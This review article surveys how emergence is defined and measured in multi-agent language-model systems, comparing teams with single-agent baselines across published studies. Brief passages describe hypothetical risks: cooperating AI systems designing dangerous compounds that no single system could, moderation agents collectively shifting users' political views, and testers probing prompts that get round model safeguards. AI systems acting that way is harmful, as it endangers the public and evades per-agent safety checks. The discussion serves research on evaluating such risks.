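# Emergent capabilities in multi-agent systems: definitions, measurement and forecasting

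## What agents, multi-agent systems and emergence are

In artificial intelligence, a multi-agent system is a set of two or more agents that affect one another by sending messages, writing to shared records or changing a shared environment. An emergent capability of such a system is a kind of task that the group can complete reliably through its members' interaction but that no member can complete alone. Ant colonies and markets are the usual comparisons, because ants build bridges that no single ant could build, and prices arise from trades that no single trader directs. Most of the AI systems now under discussion consist of large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers then equip these models with tools such as web search.

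Developers hope that a team of agents can handle work too long or too varied for one agent, while safety researchers fear that a group could acquire a dangerous ability that tests of each member would miss. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that route work to one another. Both the hope and the fear assume that interaction between agents adds capability. But a group can also outperform its members because it made more attempts, used more computation, or contains one member that is better than the agent chosen for comparison. Much of the disagreement about emergence in AI is about which of these explanations is correct, and some of it arises because researchers use the word in several incompatible senses.

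### Agents and how they connect

An AI agent is a system, usually a language model with tools and a memory, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as having four parts: a reasoning policy (in practice the language model), a set of actions it may take, an internal memory, and a decision function that turns the history so far into the next action. The agent works in a loop. The model reads the history, writes out its reasoning and picks a tool call, such as a search query or a few lines of code. The environment returns a result, and the agent adds the call and the result to the history before repeating the loop. If the history grows longer than the model can take in at once, the agent cuts it short.

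Kim and colleagues define a single-agent system as one with a single locus of reasoning, meaning one loop controlled by one running model, however many tools the loop calls. An agent that criticises and rewrites its own draft is therefore still one agent. They write an agent system as *S* = (*A*, *E*, *C*, Ω), where *A* is the set of agents, *E* is the environment they share, *C* is the topology (which agents can communicate with each other) and Ω is the orchestration policy, which determines how outputs combine, which agents may overrule others and when the work stops. The system is multi-agent if *A* contains more than one agent.

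Kim and colleagues compare four topologies. Two include an orchestrator, an agent or program that splits a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. In the table, *n* is the number of agents and *k* is the maximum number of loops each may run. The last column gives the measured extra coordination work, relative to one agent on the same task.

| Topology | Who can communicate | How the result forms | Model calls, roughly | Overhead |
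|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent with an aggregator only | The aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them | *n* × *k* | 58% |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | Rounds of debate end in a consensus | *n* × *k* per debate round | 263% |
| Centralised | The orchestrator with each worker | The orchestrator checks and merges the workers' findings | *n* × *k* per orchestrator round | 285% |
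| Hybrid | As centralised, with some links between workers | The orchestrator merges, after workers have also conferred | As centralised, plus the workers' exchanges | 515% |

The independent system is barely multi-agent, since its members never affect one another, but it is useful as a control. If agents that cannot communicate do as well as agents that can, the gain came from parallel attempts rather than interaction. This distinction matters in practice because interaction adds overhead, as the overhead column shows. A single agent keeps everything it has learned in one memory, whereas members of a team must compress what they know into messages and lose detail. Interaction has to make up for this loss before it can produce anything new.

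Agents can influence one another through a shared environment as well as through messages. *Understanding Complex Systems* (Szabo, Teo and Chengleput, 2014) models a multi-agent system as agents of several types on a grid of cells. An agent changes the state of a cell, and the new state affects what other agents do when they reach it. Insects that lay chemical trails coordinate this way without communicating directly, and software agents that edit the same files can too.

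### What it takes to have a capability

A capability is a kind of task that a system can complete reliably under stated conditions. Someone has to choose the threshold for "reliably". The conditions include the prompt, the tools, and the time and computation allowed. For arithmetic, a language model with a calculator counts as a different system from the same model without one.

It is hard to show that no member has the capability alone. An explainer from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that evaluations can generally show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. For example, a tester may fail to find, by hand, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, although an automated search might still find one. CSET adds that people discover some techniques only after a model has been trained. One is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the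 user asks a model to think step by step. It made models much better at mathematical tasks with no further training, so anyone who had tested the same models earlier would have recorded an inability that was really due to a poor choice of prompt. A claim that an agent cannot do something therefore assumes that testers have looked hard enough. A capability can stop counting as a group capability, with no change in the group, once somebody finds a prompt or a tool that lets one agent do the job.

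### Physics and philosophy: "More is different"

Most modern talk of emergence takes its slogan from *More Is Different*, by the physicist Philip Anderson (1972). Anderson fully accepted that everything reduces to simple laws, but he denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. At each level of complexity, he argued, "entirely new properties appear" and require research of their own. He therefore rejected the view that only the study of fundamental laws is fundamental science.

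Anderson's examples are molecules of increasing size. Ammonia is a small pyramid of one nitrogen and three hydrogen atoms. It turns inside out about thirty billion times a second, so over time it favours neither orientation, as the symmetry of the underlying laws requires. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of the rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips. It keeps the handedness with which it began, and a physicist describing it must treat that handedness as a fact. The laws are the same in all three cases, but the larger object no longer displays their symmetry. Anderson calls this broken symmetry. His most striking case is superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold materials, because physicists had every fundamental law they needed for 30 years before they explained it.

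Later writers who borrow Anderson's account tend to leave out two of its features. First, the change in his cases comes with scale, as matter of the same general kind gathers into larger and larger aggregates. Second, he was wary of applying the idea to other fields. He wrote that there may be no useful parallel between complexity in simple physical systems and complexity in biology or culture, except that it is often possible to take a whole apart and nearly impossible to build it up from theory.

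Some philosophers hold that a whole can have powers of its own over its parts, a view called strong emergence. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau criticizes Timothy O'Connor's version, in which a strongly emergent property depends on the properties of the parts, belongs to none of them, and has a direct "downward" influence on how they behave. Bedau finds this "uncomfortably like magic". He also sees no scientific use for it, since its defenders kept citing papers by the same two people, from some 25 years before, as evidence that it was useful in science. CSET also considers strong emergence irrelevant to neural networks.

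Bedau's more modest replacement is weak emergence. It applies to a system *S* made of small parts, with a rule *D* that governs how the parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale state *P* of the system is weakly emergent if and only if one can derive *P* from *D* and the system's external conditions (its starting state and whatever enters from outside), but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step. Finding out what the system will do therefore takes about as much work as letting it run.

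The Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead, illustrates weak emergence. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only with two or three living neighbours. A square block of four living cells never changes, because each has three living neighbours. This stability is not weakly emergent, because it can be worked out from the rules without running the game. The R pentomino, a particular pattern of five living cells, sends out debris and moving shapes in all directions, and the only known way to tell whether it will grow for ever is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, inside a region of 51 by 109 cells, and that limit on its growth is weakly emergent.

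*Strengthening Weak Emergence* traces to Wilson (2013) the objection that a criterion based on what people can derive describes human knowledge rather than the world. Bedau had tried to block this objection by basing his criterion on whether a shorter derivation exists, whether or not anyone has looked for one. Even a being with unlimited calculating speed would still have to go through the steps. He admits that in practice proof is usually lacking and that claims of weak emergence rest on experience with simulations.

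The more serious problem with using weak emergence to sort AI systems is that it covers too much. Bedau grants that even a knife's ability to slice bread might be weakly emergent from its molecules, and he accepts that weak emergence is "the rule rather than the exception". As far as anyone knows, you have to run a large language model to find out what it will write, so almost everything interesting that a single agent does is already weakly emergent. The criterion therefore does little to distinguish the behavior of multi-agent systems from that of single agents.

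### Emergence as surprise

In the 1990s, some researchers in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike behaviour in software and robots, were applying the label "emergent" to anything they had not expected. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test with three conditions, in the spirit of Alan Turing's test for intelligence. First, a designer builds the system by describing local interactions in one language. Second, an observer who knows the design describes the global behaviour in another language. Third, the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

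A simulated wasp colony, which builds realistic nests from simple rules about placing bricks, passed Ronald and colleagues' test of emergence. A wall-following robot failed, because anyone who knows its two programmed behaviours, steering towards walls and avoiding obstacles, can work out that it will travel along the wall. In 1987, three steering rules (keep your distance, match your neighbours' heading, stay near the group) made simulated birds flock and part smoothly around obstacles, and people took this as a clear instance of emergence. By the time of the test, the technique was routine in computer graphics, and Ronald and colleagues concluded that flocking arguably no longer qualified, even though the program had not changed. They accepted that the diagnosis therefore depends on how sophisticated the observer is.

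Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, later gave more weight to how long the surprise lasts. They imagine an engineer who uses simulated evolution to produce a cleaning robot. The robot picks up 72% of the rubbish it finds, which is the kind of success the engineer hoped for, but the engineer cannot explain in terms of sensors and motors how it does so. They call this "unsurprising surprise", because the outcome is expected but not explained. Even this surprise can fade as engineers gain experience with a method and come to understand it. Their definition holds up less well than their practical advice, which is to test a product much harder before selling it if nobody can explain why it works.

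### Definitions from machine learning

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) applied Anderson's slogan to the size of a single model. Its general definition, adapted from Jacob Steinhardt, is that emergence occurs when quantitative changes in a system cause qualitative changes in its behaviour. For language models, it defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. Three-digit addition is the standard example. According to figures cited in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), a model with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) got 1% of such sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

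This sense is now the dominant one in machine learning. *Emergence* (2025), a review that runs from physics to sociology, reports that Wei and colleagues' paper had more than 5,500 citations. The short definition is looser than Wei and colleagues intended, since it mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability. CSET remarks that, read literally, it would cover the difference between a professional basketball player and the same person aged five. Whether the jumps are real or an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring is a separate dispute, discussed with the evidence on sudden and gradual gains.

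Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, think machine learning researchers have lost sight of what "emergence" means. In their view, jumps and surprises are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Emergence requires at minimum a coarse-graining, a description of the system in a few large-scale variables that still predicts what it will do. In fluid dynamics, their main example, an engineer can predict the flow of water from its total mass, its pressure and a few other bulk quantities, without reference to any molecule. The large-scale variables "screen off" the small-scale detail, which makes prediction much less work.

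They list five conditions, of which at least some should hold. The parts of a system may reorganise as their number grows, in a way that permits a simpler description (scaling). The reorganisation may be rapid, as in a phase transition (criticality). The system may use compressed internal representations, or discover a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities. Finally, what it learns on one task may help it on different ones. Researchers cannot establish the internal conditions from outward behaviour alone, and must examine the system's internal workings to connect the large-scale pattern to the mechanism that produces it.

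By this standard, Krakauer and colleagues find the case for emergence in language models unproven. They sort the claims in the literature into three kinds. The first is that particular abilities improve sharply as models or training data grow. The second is that models have abilities for which nobody specifically trained them. Both assume that the ability is new and general, that the model is not drawing on memorised examples, that simpler models lack the ability, and that it was unexpected given the data. Nobody has settled any of these points conclusively. The third is that a model trained only to predict the next item builds an internal "world model". The best-known case is a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, which appeared to form a representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues consider this the most promising sort of evidence, though a later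 analysis described the same representation as a large bag of rules of thumb.

Krakauer and colleagues' discussion of engineering is directly relevant to teams of agents. Every engineered system screens off irrelevant detail, but people rarely call engineered systems emergent, because somebody designed them to produce the large-scale result. By contrast, nobody designed quartz to generate a voltage under pressure. This view seems to conflict with that of Ronald and colleagues, who apply their test only to designed systems, but the two are easier to reconcile if we consider what the designer specified. A car's designer specifies the whole car, whereas the programmer of the flocking simulation wrote rules only for individual birds, and the flock's behavior followed from them. Flocking is also on Krakauer and colleagues' own list of emergent phenomena, because a simple description of the group's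 motion still helps explain it, even now that how flocking arises is familiar.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition that applies most directly to groups. It defines emergent behaviours as those that a complex entity made of interacting parts exhibits but that none of the parts exhibits individually. It excludes mere accumulation, so a hundred agents answering a hundred times as many emails as one agent would not count as emergent behaviour.

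Szabo and colleagues work with a formal version of the same idea, which they developed from earlier work by Aleš Kubík:

*L*<sub>ξ</sub> = *L*<sub>whole</sub> − *L*<sub>sum</sub>

Here *L*<sub>whole</sub> is the set of states that the system can reach when its agents interact, and *L*<sub>sum</sub> is the set of all combinations of what the agents do without interacting. The emergent states *L*<sub>ξ</sub> are those in *L*<sub>whole</sub> but not in *L*<sub>sum</sub>. Calculating them is impractical for all but toy systems, since even ten agents with ten possible states each have ten billion combinations. Szabo and colleagues therefore use the strength of interaction in each state as a substitute for computing *L*<sub>sum</sub>. For language-model agents, Kim and colleagues' independent topology is a rough experimental substitute for *L*<sub>sum</sub>, since it shows what the agents produce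 when they cannot influence one another. Another formal approach, from information theory, uses synergy, which is the information about an outcome that is available only from several agents taken together.

### One model, one member or the whole group

Reports of "emergence" in AI often conflate findings about different things. Wei and colleagues' finding concerns individual models, with no interaction between them. Researchers train a larger network and find that it can add numbers. Hammond and colleagues carefully distinguish this usage from their own.

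Other reports describe a skill that one agent learns because other agents are present. In a 2019 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, which Hammond and colleagues cite, simulated agents played many rounds of hide-and-seek in an arena with movable objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers then learned to push ramps against the walls and climb over, and the hiders learned to put the ramps out of reach. No one rewarded the agents for handling objects. Competition drove the learning, because each side had to respond to the other's new strategies. The skills could not have arisen without this interaction, but a seeker that has learned to use a ramp carries that skill in its own network. Hammond and colleagues therefore classify such cases under selection pressure and reserve the term "emergence" for the collective.

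A group can also have a capability that none of its members has alone. A standard example is a termite colony, which builds mounds proficiently even though a single termite may be unable to build one. A hypothetical AI example combines separate systems that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals. Working together in a cycle of testing and revision, they might design dangerous compounds far beyond the ability of any one system. A practical way to distinguish group capabilities from individual ones is to remove an agent from the group and see what it can still do. A seeker that has learned to use ramps keeps that skill, but the system that predicts molecular properties cannot synthesise chemicals by itself.

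Hammond and colleagues also separate emergent capabilities from emergent goals. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in ascribing a goal to something whenever doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Treating a termite colony as aiming to build a mound helps to predict what it will do, but treating a single termite that way does not. A group might have a goal that it is unable to achieve, or be able to do something that it never tends towards. Their hypothetical AI example is a set of moderation programs on a social network. Each program only raises engagement or filters out content that users dislike, but together they steadily shift the political views of the whole user population, as if that were their goal. In early 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of simple termite-like robots that build structures without central control, but of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

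### Four agents write a financial report

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate group capability with an example in which Agent A, the orchestrator, has to produce a financial analysis of a company. It sends Agent B, which can search, to find market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in parsing documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D, which can execute code, analyses the trends. Agent A then writes up the results. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the group has a capability that none of its members has.

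| Definition | Is the report emergent? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson | No | Four unlike parts do four jobs; no new property comes from an increase in scale |
| Strong emergence | No | Everything that happens comes from the agents' own tool calls and messages |
| Bedau, weak emergence | Yes, but so is one agent's work | Only a run reveals what the report will contain |
| Ronald and colleagues, surprise | Briefly, if at all | The division of labour explains the result |
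| Wei and colleagues | Does not apply | The definition compares models of different sizes |
| Krakauer and colleagues | Not on this evidence | Nobody has produced a simpler description that predicts the team's behaviour |
| Hammond and colleagues | Yes, if each agent has only its own tool | The whole does what no part does |

Surprise is the least stable test of emergence because it depends on what the observer expects. A manager may be astonished that four limited programs produced the first report, but will expect the next quarter's. If the report was emergent in spring and is not in summer, although the agents, their tools and their messages have not changed, the word described the manager's expectations. The report doesn't meet a test of more lasting surprise either, because no gap in explanation remains. B fetches, C extracts, D calculates and A writes, and these steps explain the report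 as fully as the wall-following robot's rules explain its behavior. The team would be a better candidate if, for example, it began to catch accounting errors that none of its instructions mentioned, and nobody could trace how it did so.

Adding a missing component can give a system a new ability without that ability being emergent. A car, for example, cannot drive without its gearbox. Krakauer and colleagues argue that the same is true of software. A program that works only once its last component is in place shows a sudden gain in performance, but the gain is not an emergent property. Wei and colleagues' definition would therefore include abilities that are not emergent if it were adapted to count agents instead of parameters. Three agents without D produce no trend analysis and four agents including D produce one, so the ability would meet the adapted definition even though D only supplies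 a missing component.

The example satisfies only Hammond and colleagues' definition, and that result depends on what "viewed individually" means. If B may search but not run code, and D may run code but not search, then neither can write the report alone, because someone divided the tools that way. The obvious reply is to give one agent all the tools.

Kim and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on Finance Agent, a benchmark of tasks for an entry-level financial analyst. Every configuration had the same tools and the same cap on total iterations. Averaged over nine language models, a single agent scored 0.349 and a centralised team scored 0.631. A single agent with a full set of tools can evidently do a fair part of the work, so the claim that no single agent has the capability is false here. A claim about reliability might still hold, depending on the success rate required to count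 as capable. If the threshold is 50%, only the team qualifies, whereas both qualify at 30% and neither does at 90%.

Interaction does not account for the whole difference between those two scores. The independent team, whose members could not communicate and whose aggregator only joined their outputs together, scored about 0.55, which is 57% higher than the single agent. It also clears the 50% threshold, and its gain over the single agent is about seven-tenths of the centralised team's gain. Coordination through an orchestrator can account for at most the remaining 0.08 or so.

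## Testing a team against a fair single-agent baseline

The simplest test of a group capability is to give the same task to a team and to a single agent and see whether only the team succeeds. The result depends heavily on which single agent the tester picks. In the financial example, none of four agents with one tool each could write the report alone, but one agent with all the tools could do a fair part of it. A tester can choose among at least five baselines, and beating each one fails to rule out a different explanation for the team's success.

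| Single-agent baseline | What could still explain the team's win |
|---|---|
| The average member | One member is much better than the rest |
| The best member | The team had more tools, information or attempts |
| One agent with every tool and all the information | The team made more attempts or used more computation |
| Many independent attempts | The team used more computation on each attempt |
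| One agent with a matched budget | The match covered only one resource, or one long run was a poor use of the budget |

When a team mixes strong and weak models, comparing it with its average member gives a different result from comparing it with its best member. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) built teams in which a lead agent ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its workers ran Luna, a much cheaper model from the same family. When the Luna workers wrote code for the lead to integrate, the team scored below Sol working alone. The same team would probably have looked successful if it had been compared with a single Luna agent.

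Splitting information among agents, like splitting tools, can create an apparent group capability. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, had five copies of a small open model choose between four candidates, so random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. All five saw four clues that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further clues that favoured the right one. After debating, the agents chose correctly 18% of the time. One agent that saw all the clues was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). The debate seems to have helped a great deal only when compared with a vote among thirty agents with the same partial views, which used nearly the same number of tokens and was right 1% of the time. That comparison is fair only if nobody could have put the clues together, for example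 because the law forbids two hospitals to share records.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a general reason why an agent with all the information is hard to beat. Agents in a team compute their messages *M* from the context *C*, which a single agent could have read directly. By a standard theorem of information theory, the messages cannot carry more information about the correct answer *Y* than the context does: *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*). The argument assumes that the single agent makes full use of its context, which real models do not. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, a team that worked through the question in steps did better than the single agent.

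### What repeated attempts can do

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 10% of the time. Twenty independent attempts all fail with probability 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%, so at least one succeeds about 88% of the time. If a program can recognise success, as a test suite can for code, the user can keep an attempt that passed and get this 88% success rate without any interaction between agents. A team of twenty such agents that succeeds 80% of the time therefore does worse than twenty independent attempts, although it does much better than a single attempt.

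This calculation is valid only if the attempts are independent, which can't be determined from an average success rate. An agent that always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine also averages 10%, but its success rate is still 10% after twenty attempts. The calculation also depends on the checker. Without it, someone has to choose among twenty answers, about two of which are right, and a majority vote will pick a right one only if the wrong answers mostly differ from each other.

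Many tasks have a graded score instead of a pass mark. For these, *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard approximation. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of *N* attempts is expected to score about μ + σ√(2 ln *N*). The second term grows very slowly. Going from ten attempts to a hundred adds only about one standard deviation, so a team can win if communication raises the mean by more than that.

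Researchers have often compared a team with only a single attempt by one agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies and found 123 cases in which a team beat a single attempt and the study also reported a baseline of several independent samples. In 53 of these, the team did not beat the repeated samples. In one study, a single run answered 67.0% of questions correctly on average, and a debate between five agents answered 71.5%. A majority vote on the five agents' initial answers scored 74.7%, so the debate made the result worse. These figures do not represent the field as a whole, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits and most of the 53 leads that disappeared were too small to distinguish from noise in the first place.

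The team's and baseline's budgets rarely match exactly, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that they do not have to. A team can be credited with a gain only if the baseline used at least as much of the resource being compared as the team did. A baseline that performed as well as the team while using no more of that resource is enough to rule out a gain.

### 260 configurations

Kim and colleagues posted their comparison in December 2025 with 180 configurations and later extended it to 260. Each configuration is one model in one architecture on one benchmark. The comparison was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). The five architectures are a single agent and the four topologies described earlier. The nine models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet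 4.5. Kim and colleagues kept prompts and tools the same throughout. They matched computation by capping the total number of iterations, so a single agent got more rounds than each member of a team.

The table gives average single-agent scores and the relative change for two kinds of team. The three benchmarks on which single agents scored below 45% come first.

| Benchmark | Work | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
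|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 0.349 | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 0.318 | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 0.344 | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 0.629 | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 0.522 | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in *Minecraft* | 0.568 | −70.0% | −50.3% |

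Decentralised teams did best on web search (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, but results varied widely.

The agents' logs help explain the two extremes. To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe lookup to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful. In financial analysis, by contrast, one agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings or assessed operations, without waiting for one another.

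The independent teams are a weak substitute for the repeated attempts in the previous calculation, because each member had only a share of the budget and nobody voted on the outputs or checked them. The 70% loss on PlanCraft therefore does not show that repeated full-length attempts would fail there.

Computation is also less closely matched than it sounds. Kim and colleagues state that all systems had the same total of reasoning tokens, 4,800 per trial on average. But they also report that single agents achieved about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as centralised teams, with almost the same overall success rate (46.6% and 46.3%). Both can be true only if the token count used to calculate efficiency was about three times as high for the teams. Extra computation can't explain why teams lost on some tasks, but it may explain part of their gain on Finance Agent.

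Kim and colleagues also report that independent systems amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised ones 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Measured by failed tasks instead, the amplification is only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks on average and single agents 53%. It is also unclear what a coordination failure would be in a system whose members never communicate, and in their own classification of errors Kim and colleagues put such failures at zero for independent systems.

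### Predicting the best architecture

Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression formula that predicts a configuration's success rate from measured properties, including the model's general capability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single-agent score, and measures of coordination such as overhead and message density. The formula also multiplies some of these properties together, so that the effect of one can depend on another. They tested the formula by repeatedly fitting it to four-fifths of the configurations and predicting the success rates of the rest.

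The formula's cross-validated *R*² was 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations it was not fitted to. A much simpler formula, with only capability, tools and number of agents, reached 0.360, so all the coordination measures together added almost nothing to predictive accuracy. One likely reason is that Kim and colleagues used a single value of each measure per architecture across every benchmark, so the formula could not reflect that an architecture might have heavy overhead on one task and little on another.

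The 45% threshold comes from the same formula. One of its terms multiplies the single-agent score by the number of agents (on a logarithmic scale), and its coefficient is negative (−0.236), so additional agents help less as the single agent gets better. Kim and colleagues divided the coefficient for the number of agents alone, 0.040, by 0.236 and got a break-even point equivalent to a score of about 45%. The 0.040 is very uncertain (95% interval −0.074 to 0.155), so the break-even point is too.

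Kim and colleagues call this saturation their most robust finding, but their robustness checks support a weaker claim. When they allowed for the similarity between configurations on the same benchmark, the multiplied term was no longer statistically significant. The single-agent score on its own remained significant, with a positive coefficient, but this means only that tasks which are easy for one agent tend to be easy for teams too. The threshold was right for 15 of the 16 pairs of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. It is believable as a rough tendency, since an agent that already scores 90% leaves little to gain, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Single agents scored about the same on SWE-bench Verified and PlanCraft, but centralised teams lost 3% on SWE-bench Verified and 50% on PlanCraft.

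The formula picked the best of the five architectures for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random guessing and 54% for a formula based on model capability alone. But it had been fitted to other models' results on the same benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues held out a whole benchmark, the formula predicted success rates on it poorly. It should therefore be useful for choosing an architecture for a new model on familiar tasks, but much less useful for a new kind of task.

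### One agent with a library of skills

Many teams consist of one model under several sets of instructions, such as a solver and a verifier. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) describes converting three such teams into single agents with skills. A skill has a description, which the model uses to decide when to use the skill, and instructions for carrying it out. It may also call an external tool. To convert a team, Li lists what each agent can do, writes each item as a skill, and adds instructions so that the output of one skill fits the input of the next.

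With GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, the single agent used 54% fewer tokens than the team and took half as long. It scored 92% on school mathematics, compared with the team's 94%, and 88% on questions that require several facts, compared with 84%. Both scored 100% on a programming test, but this is weak evidence because Li checked only that the code was syntactically valid.

Li argues that a team can be converted without loss into a single agent with a library of skills only if its steps can run in sequence, its members have no private information and they all run the same model. That rules out debates and parallel sampling. Where conversion works, the team's ability came from the model and its instructions, and using several agents only made the system more expensive to run. However, in tests with libraries of 5 to 200 skills, the model became much less reliable at choosing the right skill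 once the library passed a certain size, especially when skills were similar. Letting it choose a category first and then a skill within it restored much of the accuracy, so even a large library may not need a team.

### Are matched budgets fair to teams?

Advocates of teams can object that a matched budget removes the advantage they want from a team. A single agent stops improving beyond a certain amount of computation, whereas a team can keep benefiting from more and may finish sooner.

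Tran and Kiela compared one agent with five team designs on questions that require a chain of facts, and varied how many tokens each system could use for reasoning. The single agent's average accuracy barely changed, from 41.8% with 1,000 tokens to 42.6% with 10,000. Debating teams gained more from the extra tokens, rising from 38.8% to 42.0%, but this only brought them roughly level with the single agent.

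Teams can outperform a single agent on longer tasks. Wang and colleagues gave agents a problem in classifying the nodes of a network and found that extending a single agent's session from six hours to twelve raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents that worked for six hours each and shared notes scored about five points more for the same total time. However, independent attempts can also use the extra computation, and they are a harder baseline to beat than one long run.

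Wang and colleagues also tested that baseline on twelve tasks in which a program scores every solution. With a budget of 100 agents running the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the best of ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 independent agents on ten tasks. On a formal mathematics task, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best independent agent scored 19.0. Each "best of ten teams" result is based on very little data, because there were only ten or eleven team runs per task. Comparing an average team of ten with the best of ten independent agents is more reliable and better isolates the effect of communication. On the network problem, the team scored 79.0 and the best independent agent scored 69.1, with the same number of agents working for the same time. Teams also won this comparison on most of the other tasks.

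Results depended heavily on team design. The successful teams had no manager, and their members posted results to a shared forum. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with an orchestrator, teams did worse than independent agents on all three tasks they examined. A single team of 100 also did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where they compared the two. A poor result for one design is therefore weak evidence against teams in general.

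Samway and colleagues found that teams usually took longer than a single agent to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. Teams running GPT-5.6 Sol produced better programs than one Sol agent, but cost three to seven times as much and took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long, partly because the lead waited for its workers. Samway and colleagues deliberately left budgets unmatched and measured how much improvement each extra dollar bought. This measure is useful to a customer, but it cannot separate the effect of interaction from that of spending more. In one experiment that does bear on interaction, letting agents message one another while they worked, as well as report to the lead at the end, brought no improvement.

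### Newer models

The models in Kim and colleagues' study are now more than a year old, so its results could overstate or understate how much teamwork helps current models. Better models leave less room for a team to improve on them, but they may also be better at using what their teammates find. Newer results are mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together performed worse than one alone. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and found that teams added little on tasks that were easy for it but still clearly outperformed a single agent on hard ones. If that pattern is general, the gains from teamwork will shift to harder tasks as models improve.

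Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, give the clearest case of a team beating repeated attempts. They tested agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, 25 unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The agents in each team shared a log but had no assigned roles. Teams of five completed 8.0% of games on average, against 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. Matching the teams took 33 independent agents and 4.9 times as many tokens. However, the independent agents were ahead when each agent had produced fewer than about 400,000 tokens.

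The gain came from only a few of the games. In one of them, a single agent succeeded 9.4% of the time, close to the 10% used in the earlier calculation. At least one of five independent agents would complete that game about 40% of the time, but teams of five completed it every time. In another game, LP85, none of 64 single agents succeeded, while 13 of 20 teams did.

A single agent might still be able to complete LP85 occasionally despite the 64 failures, since an agent with a true success rate of 4.6% would fail 64 times in a row about one time in twenty. But at least one of five independent agents with that rate would succeed only 21% of the time. With ten agents, which roughly allows for the teams' heavier use of tokens, the figure would be 38%, well below the teams' 65%. For agents running Sonnet 4.6, completing LP85 reliably on this budget is therefore a group capability by any of the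 baselines above that Park and colleagues' data can test. This may no longer be true of newer models, since Park and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra now easily does well on the benchmark.

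## Measuring synergy between agents with information theory

Comparing scores can show that a team does better than one agent on the same budget, but not how the agents' contributions combine. Researchers can study this with information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication. They record what each agent does in every round, then calculate how well these records predict an outcome, first separately and then together. Synergy is the information about the outcome that the combined records contain but no single record does.

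### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

The basic quantity is mutual information, *I*(*X*; *Y*), the amount by which knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An agent's vote carries one bit about a fair coin toss if it always matches the result, and none if it is unrelated to the toss. Mutual information is zero only if two quantities are independent, so it captures nonlinear relationships that ordinary correlation can miss.

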